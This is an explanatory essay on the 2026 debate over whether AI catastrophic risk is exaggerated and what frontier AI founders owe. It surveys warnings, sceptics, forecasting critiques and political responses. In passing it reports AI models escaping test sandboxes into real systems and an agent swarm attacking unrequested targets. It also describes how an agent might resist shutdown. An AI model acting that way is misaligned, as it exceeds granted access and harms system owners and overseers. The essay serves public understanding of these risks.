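# Whether AI Risk Is Exaggerated, and What Founders Owe for What They Build

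## How the dispute arose and the two questions in it

Some people who build artificial intelligence think it could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Others, in government and in AI research, think the fear is exaggerated. The disagreement is more than ten years old, but in September 2026 it moved to the centre of American politics. The heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and some also called for government rules. President Donald Trump and senior figures around him answered that the alarm was overdone, or that companies afraid of their own products could simply slow down.

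The companies in question are frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. The standard examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "Founders" here means the people who started these companies, or who lead them with real control over what they build. A founder may have duties that the company doesn't, and vice versa.

The danger at issue is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with human extinction as the extreme case. People could cause such harm by misusing a model, for instance to make a biological weapon. It could also come from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Both worries are more pressing because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. Each generation may then arrive sooner than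 the last, leaving people less time to check it.

### Warnings before 2026

In 2014 the best-known warnings about AI came from outside the AI laboratories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how hard it might be to control a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field. Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that October that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Many researchers were not persuaded. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Some of the people who were alarmed went on to build the technology themselves. Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, and a group that included Dario Amodei left it to start Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic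 has presented itself ever since as the more safety-minded of the leading companies, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

By 2023 the argument had moved inside the industry. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Musk signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, refused because he rejected the letter's premise, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, refused because he thought it asked for too little. Timnit Gebru, Emily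 Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harms companies were already doing. They wanted regulation that would hold the builders accountable for their products. No pause followed, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still held that one in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, but LeCun again did not. This statement was easier for a chief executive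 to sign because it named a danger without specifying who had to act on it.

### September 2026

The latest round of the dispute began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, over 1,100 people who worked at the frontier companies urged Washington, in an open letter, to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders were among those who signed (Fortune, 2026). Pacing means slowing gains in model capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up.

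On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not be making this decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*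 (2026), he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but was concerned about what a race would lead it to do. He had worked there for only four months, after spending the rest of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so his knowledge of Anthropic's habits is limited. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which partly answers the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value, though he still holds equity in OpenAI.

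Coxon's resignation was, by Fortune's count, at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier companies since 2023. It differed from the earlier ones because of the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making models pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising models whose output people cannot easily check, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) dates all three men's posts to the night of 8 September, while Stanciuc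 dates Hubinger's reply to the following day. The writer Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Hubinger's figure is a personal degree of belief. There is no record of past cases to check it against, and the Axios editors, who wanted Congress to pay attention, conceded in the same article that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". The post is much better evidence about opinion inside Anthropic than about the risk itself. A senior person responsible for the work believed this and said so under his own name while still employed there.

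Politicians took up the issue at once. On 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. Two developments had changed his mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed measures ranging from outside evaluators working inside each company, to common limits among companies in democratic countries, to agreements with authoritarian governments.

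Altman and Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Hassabis agreed as well (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). This was a remarkable show of unity among close rivals, but agreeing in a social media post is easy, and there were fewer firm commitments. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. He also told Fortune that he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

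Trump responded a day later, on Sunday 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising them, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said the United States was ahead of China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium for the same reason and said he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's panel of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI lead until March, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if they were frightened, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

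Trump returned to the subject on Monday 14 September, posting that the only AI guardrail the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance told reporters that Americans should not be scared, and that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). By 16 September he had also told the companies not to build a Frankenstein and then ask the government to regulate it (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026).

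On 21 September, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

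### How large the danger is, and who must act on it

The dispute involved two disagreements. The first is about how likely a catastrophe is, what kind it would be and how soon it might happen. That is a question of fact and forecast, and evidence bears on it even where the evidence is poor. The second is about whether founders and their companies should restrain themselves or governments should make rules that apply equally to every company. Facts about AI models settle less of this question, because the answer also depends on what people owe to those they put at risk, how far one trusts companies or governments, and whether a company that acts alone achieves anything.

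Warnings about AI refer to dangers of different sizes. Hubinger's 10% estimate is for the death of all humans within ten years. The most immediate danger in Amodei's essay is much smaller. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A person can think the botnet is likely but extinction is remote. Trump did not distinguish between the two in his remarks in Ireland.

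People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about responsibility for it. The loudest voices in September either feared AI and wanted rules or doubted the danger and wanted none, but some people fear AI and oppose rules, and others doubt the danger and still want them.

| | Builders should act by their own decision | Governments should bind builders by rules |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is large | Altman: OpenAI need not wait for legislation | Amodei; Sanders |
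| The danger is exaggerated | Trump: the warnings are overblown, and a voluntary accord is enough | Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell: the extinction talk distracts, and regulation should hold builders to account |

Some of these classifications are rough. Altman is the closest match for his position, but an imperfect one, because he also welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. He argued that OpenAI could begin without one. Vance is harder to classify than his Trojan horse remark suggests. He told Americans not to be scared and distrusted the companies' motives, but he also called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026).

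Sacks does not fit either row. He wrote that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and that he supported their decision to slow down if it was frightening enough. A person can accept this conditional statement whatever they think of the danger. People often treat it and Trump's claim that the fear is overblown as a single rebuttal. The two are compatible, but neither supports the other, and if the fear is overblown, there is little reason to tell anyone to stop.

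A person can consistently doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still demand accountability from founders, although this is the combination of views people most easily overlook. Gebru and her co-authors based their case on harms they already saw. A company can owe something to the people its product injures this year whether or not a later product might kill everyone, so disproving the risk of extinction would not be enough to show that founders owe nothing.

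### What it means to be responsible

"Responsible" has at least three senses in this dispute. Suppose the brakes fail on a new car and the driver hits a cyclist. The maker is causally responsible if its faulty brake brought about the collision. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame, which depends on what its people knew and did. Its engineers deserve blame if they saw the brake fail in testing and shipped it anyway, but may deserve none if they tested it properly and missed a flaw that nobody could have found. The maker is legally responsible if it must answer for the harm in law, and lawmakers choose when that applies. If they require proof of carelessness, a careful maker pays nothing, but under strict liability, which needs no such proof, even a careful maker pays.

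Each kind of responsibility can hold without the others. The careful maker has caused an injury but does not deserve blame, and owes no damages where the law requires proof of carelessness. If the reckless engineers' brake never fails on the road, they have injured nobody and may owe no damages, but they still deserve blame for risking other people's lives. A firm that buys the carmaker may inherit its debts to injured cyclists even if the firm caused no collisions and did nothing wrong.

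The law can also address harm before or after it happens. Prior regulation sets rules in advance, such as requirements for testing, licensing or disclosure. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that has already happened. Carmakers face both. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of car before the maker may sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall later. In either place, the injured cyclist can sue.

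Liability and regulation were both under discussion in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks reminded the companies of their exposure to product-liability claims and told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede it. Amodei wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company before anything worse happened. Coxon made a moral accusation, that people are gambling with others' lives. If that is true, they are to blame whether or not any law forbids the gamble, and even if it succeeds.

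## The view that catastrophe is unlikely

Trump gave little argument when he called the warnings exaggerated, but several computer scientists have argued the point more fully. Andrew Ng thinks the fear of AI repeats an old pattern. Yann LeCun thinks today's models are too limited to take over anything, and that smarter ones would have no desire to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect powerful AI but think society will absorb it slowly. They also think nobody can usefully estimate the probability of extinction, which wouldn't show that the probability is low even if true.

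### Earlier technology panics

Ng made his case in *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his newsletter's readers, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. He wrote that he could not see how AI might lead to extinction. He also endorsed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. His examples, taken from the website Pessimists Archive, were past fears that novels would corrupt the young, that elevators caused brain fever, that recorded sound harmed babies and that the car, the "devil wagon", would destroy the world.

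In September 2026, Andrew Ng called the AI extinction warnings science fiction and a publicity wave meant to shape regulation, which is much the same as what he told a US Senate forum in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

This argument has some merit as a point about base rates. Alarms about new technology are common and most come to nothing, so a new one deserves suspicion until evidence arrives. But a list of foolish fears leaves out the sensible ones. Physicists were right to fear nuclear weapons, and chemists were right about the gases that thinned the ozone layer. Unlike the alarm about brain fever, those warnings described a mechanism that other experts could examine. Ng partly conceded this in 2023, when he wrote that the fear of AI had "buy-in from prominent scientists" and that he felt an ethical duty to talk to some of them.

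In *Some of All Fears*, the technology writer Andrew Sharp (2026) makes a narrower version of the argument that is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the same people talking about the same technology. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, which was weak by later standards, was too dangerous to release. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. The first fear looks silly now, and the second has not come true so far. This record is a good reason to discount Amodei's dates, including the 6 to 12 months he gave for a swarm that could take over the internet. It is a weaker reason to dismiss extinction, because people can only look back on a warning of extinction if it did not come true.

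The argument from past panics is about the people who give warnings and does not depend on what AI can do, so the abilities that models gained in 2026 do not affect it.

### What present models lack

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His main reason is that the large language models behind today's products learn mostly from text, which contains only a small part of what people know about the world.

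LeCun supports this with arithmetic, which ITHome's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports from a recent interview. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the word-sized pieces into which software cuts text. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in some 115 terabytes through the eyes. That is at least as much raw data as the largest models receive, and it shows how objects move and what causes what. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" instead at a startup, AMI Labs.

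Yann LeCun rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development in Seoul on 12 October, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He added that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear.

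The arithmetic has a few problems. It counts bytes, but most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before. People born blind also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. Companies no longer train their best models on text alone, either. They add images and video, and they let models practise on tasks and learn from the results. So even if LeCun is right that text isn't enough, he could be wrong about current systems.

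In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is the more serious problem for his argument, because software matters a great deal in this dispute. Amodei's botnet would need great skill at breaking into computers but very little understanding of the physical world. Building better AI is also mostly software and mathematics, so a system that is weak in the physical world could still speed up the development of one that isn't.

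Events have weakened this argument more than any of the other older sceptical arguments. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records LeCun arguing in 2025 that language models spend a fixed amount of computation on every answer and cannot think at length about hard problems. Developers now routinely let models work longer on harder problems. The claim about the physical world survives, and it matters for any scenario in which AI has to run factories or laboratories without people.

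LeCun's view is also less reassuring over the long run than it sounds. In the same 2025 account, he thought human-level AI was possible within five to ten years using other methods, which his company is working on. If he succeeds, machines will have the abilities he now finds missing, so his confidence about that later period has to rest on the goals those machines would have.

### Intelligence and the will to dominate

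On this view, people who fear a takeover are confusing intelligence with ambition. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that humans seek power because evolution shaped them, as social animals, to compete for survival and status. Engineers build machines without that history, so there is no reason to expect the drive to appear along with the intelligence. Andreessen was blunter in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is code that people build and own. LeCun still uses the argument. According to the title of a translated clip posted in November, he observes that the smartest people often have no desire to rule (Web3天空之城, 2026, *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*).

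People who give the standard reply accept all of this. Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, which is also LeCun's premise. He then pointed out that money, computing power, and not getting switched off help with almost every goal. Suppose a company gives an agent wide permissions and tells it to keep a service running no matter what. The agent has a reason to stop anyone from shutting it down, even if it has no pride or lust for power. If there is a danger, it comes from an agent being good at a badly chosen task.

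LeCun's remark about the summer's incidents fits this picture better than his own. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test models. If he is right, the agents' lack of any will to dominate did not stop them from breaking into real systems.

LeCun wants engineers to make future AI systems safe by construction, by building them to pursue explicit objectives within fixed guardrails. He compares the result with air travel, and said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. That is a fair hope, but flying became safe after decades in which investigators studied crashes and regulators refused to certify unsafe designs. According to Digital Watch, his comparison also includes regulation alongside careful engineering. The analogy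 is therefore a reason not to panic, but also a reason not to leave builders unregulated. It also describes systems that nobody has built yet. For language models, LeCun relies on fine-tuning, further training that teaches a model not to give dangerous answers. Hubinger, whose job is to make such training work, has said his company does not yet have a plan that would work for superintelligence.

The journalist Carl Franzen goes further than LeCun in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), suggesting that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This conflicts with LeCun's argument, because if intelligence doesn't bring a desire to rule, it doesn't bring affection for people either. Franzen also suggests, more usefully, that people would have other powerful AIs on their side.

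This disagreement has barely changed since 2019, even though models have become more capable, because it is about their aims. Only evidence of how models behave when their instructions differ from what their makers intended could settle it.

### The slow pace of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative and which they also call normal. Their view doesn't depend on AI being weak or harmless. The name misled people, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explained that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They use the phrase to describe AI now, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

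The prediction depends on distinguishing several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use those products, and use gradually spreads through the economy. Each step can only happen so fast. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system must still test it, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, however fast AI research advances. In the meantime, they expect people to stay in charge and to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

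The economic half of this has held up. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts that growth has been average, unemployment is under 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept one point in Thompson's objection about danger. They write that slow adoption by organisations does not hold back an attacker. A criminal can use a capable model without an organisation's approval. The argument that slow adoption protects jobs therefore does not extend to cyberattacks or engineered diseases. For those risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate claim, that defenders can keep up if society invests in resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that finds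 software flaws by bombarding code with odd inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders gained more from them than attackers did. For biological weapons, they point to the steps that come after getting the information, such as obtaining materials and laboratory skill, where screening can stop an attacker.

In the internet's early days, fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time, and they call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. That assessment is in tension with a slide from a World Bank presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan summed up the state of preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". Slow adoption gives a society time to prepare, but the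 US government has so far used little of it.

Another, more basic objection comes from the blogger theahura, who argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole debate depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. The post suggests this could be achieved by paying enough people to record themselves doing a task and training the next model on the recordings. Sceptics could once put the burden of proof on those who expected such progress, but theahura thinks it has now shifted. The post is about jobs, but its argument also applies to control. If AI can supervise AI as well as people can, competition will push firms to let it, and the future in which people spend their days controlling AI looks less secure.

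Narayanan and Kapoor describe their scenario as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. A person can agree with them about the median and still think, as Hubinger does, that there is a one in ten chance of something terrible.

### "The missing quadrant"

Recursive self-improvement is the strongest challenge to their view, because a company can use AI to build better AI internally, without waiting for outside institutions such as hospitals to adopt it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He added that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

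On 10 November he, Kapoor and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL and set out its outlook. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They chart responses to it by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, since they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. The three say some of the industry's fiercest critics score the same way, and therefore see slowing capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. Defenders of existing professions and rules score low on potential and high on bottlenecks, while the "missing" position takes both seriously.

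Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptics about the trials, but go on to ask how regulators could make testing faster without making it worse.

They have begun to collect evidence on self-improvement. Most evaluations use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI has advanced rapidly on those tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between this progress and progress on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. This is the right sort of test because forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI being able to do such research. But it is one early result that may be out of date within months, and the researchers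 intend to repeat the test. AI can also make its builders faster without being able to conduct good research unaided.

The essay changes the "normal technology" position. In 2025 its proponents expected slow effects and regarded superintelligence as a confused idea. In 2026 they still reject the idea of a single machine remaking society by itself, but they want self-improvement to be measured and early warning given of it. They want alignment research to continue as one defence among several, with resilience at the centre. They seem to be arguing that people who fear catastrophe rely on a single defence, not that catastrophe won't happen.

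### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues against basing policy on estimates like Hubinger's 10%. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and that a probability is only as good as the method used to produce it. They identify three ways to justify a probability estimate.

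Forecasters can estimate a risk from past frequencies, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Human extinction through AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but they can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

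Theory can sometimes be used to estimate a risk when there are no records of similar events. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives the energy needed to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments behave, and no comparable theory covers those. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions much less reliable than those used for asteroids, and the estimate doesn't show whether such a system could be controlled.

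The remaining evidence is expert judgement. In the most careful exercise that proponents of this view know of, a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. Participants tried hard to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

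Narayanan and Kapoor argue mathematically that a forecaster's record, however good, can't in practice reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. The forecasters differ only on events below this floor, ε = 0.01, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, the accurate forecaster's average advantage under the common logarithmic scoring rule is of order ε, so the advantage across all events is of order ε². Random variation in the average score shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts. For the advantage to be detectable, 1/√N has to be smaller than ε², which makes N about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under another common rule, the Brier score, it takes about a trillion forecasts.

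They also suspect that the errors tend to make the estimates too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

All this is persuasive about the numbers, but a reader who commented beneath the essay pointed out that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development was not only unnecessary but likely to *increase* the risk, and if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. They argue in their defence that whoever wants to limit freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller,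 and a government that does nothing because it lacks a reliable estimate is still taking a risk.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that probability is a poor fit for the problem and proposes using two numbers instead, Belief and Plausibility. A die with three hidden faces illustrates the difference. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Belief in a star is one in six, the share of faces known to have one. Plausibility is four in six, the share that could have one. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, but that answer wouldn't show how much is unknown. Similarly, an expert who gives extinction a 25% chance may have solid evidence on both sides, or almost none on either. In the second case, Lohn calculates, Belief could be 0.1% and Plausibility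 99.7%.

This seems a better conclusion than either Hubinger's figure or Trump's dismissal. It also raises a problem for the other sceptics, because LeCun's "zero concerns", like Hubinger's estimate, is a judgement about an unprecedented event with no reference class. More capable models do not make this way of estimating risk more reliable, so the critique is as sound in 2026 as it was in 2024. Research on how models behave can help because, as Lohn notes, it slowly replaces ignorance with measurable frequencies.

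### What the September sceptics fear instead

Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay set off a run of commentary that called the alarm misplaced. Very little of it was relaxed about AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within two days. He considered Coxon a credible witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and defended him against smears. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he had never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing everyone. Sharp listed some of the obstacles: biological weapons are very difficult to make, nuclear launches need several people to act, and banks keep offline backups.

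A common answer is that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. That works in chess because the rules are fixed and the champion has the advantage in every part of the game. It is disputed whether greater intelligence gives as broad an advantage in the physical world, so Marcus can reasonably ask for the specific steps. His demand has less force against smaller catastrophes. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would not require any deaths, and the obstacles Sharp lists would not prevent most of it.

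Marcus fears concentrated power. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has drawn investors to the frontier companies, making those companies richer and stronger, and that helping OpenAI and Anthropic grow could turn out to be one of humanity's worst mistakes. Franzen fears people who will use AI to oppress and kill others. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that attention to extinction hides economic and social upheaval as AI changes how people work and communicate. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the problem starts with vocabulary, because talk of rogue minds and talk of utopia both misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking.

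None of these writers offers much evidence on whether talk of extinction crowds out these other concerns. Attention to one danger might just as easily lead people to ask about the others.

Sharp comes closest to reassurance. He accepts that some kind of self-improving AI will exist soon, and can imagine stray agents running on rented computers and scamming people to pay the rent. He doubts they would have plans of their own, or that people would be helpless against them. Cal Newport, who was shocked by the replies to Coxon, is also a sceptic. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he expects lesser harms that are worrying and "entirely avoidable". He points out that language models are only one branch of AI, and that the systems which fold proteins and drive cars draw very little on them. Slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore not stall AI as a whole,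 and a person who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support slowing them.

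## The view that the warnings serve the companies

Some sceptics ask why people who sell AI talk so much about its dangers, whereas Newport and Marcus argue mainly about what AI can do. Ng's charge of a publicity wave and Vance's "Trojan horse" remark are both about motive, and critics on the left had said similar things years earlier.

Critics usually combine three separate claims: that talk of doom advertises the product, that it helps companies win rules that shut out competitors, and that it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. All three could be true even if AI really is about to kill people.

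### Doom as advertising

A warning that AI might end the world implies that AI is powerful, so it can also promote the companies that build it. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. In this myth, the danger of the inventions shows how brilliant the men are. Ball doesn't accuse them of lying, and thinks they now seem to believe the myth. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both assume the software is enormously powerful, which is what someone selling it would most like customers to assume.

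The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and presents them as dangers. He was writing mostly about academics and journalists. A professor who warns that an app can control minds is repeating what the app's maker tells advertisers, probably without realising that this helps the company.

Warnings may advertise AI by making it look more impressive, whatever the speaker intends. This is plausible, though neither Ball nor Vinsel measures it. A stronger claim is that executives give warnings *because* doing so helps them sell. That claim can be roughly checked against what different executives have said.

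Leaders of most of the largest companies selling AI have played down fears about it. If fear helped sell AI, they should all be spreading it. The warnings came from Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, said in a 2016 interview that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told The New Yorker the same year that AI was only processing data.

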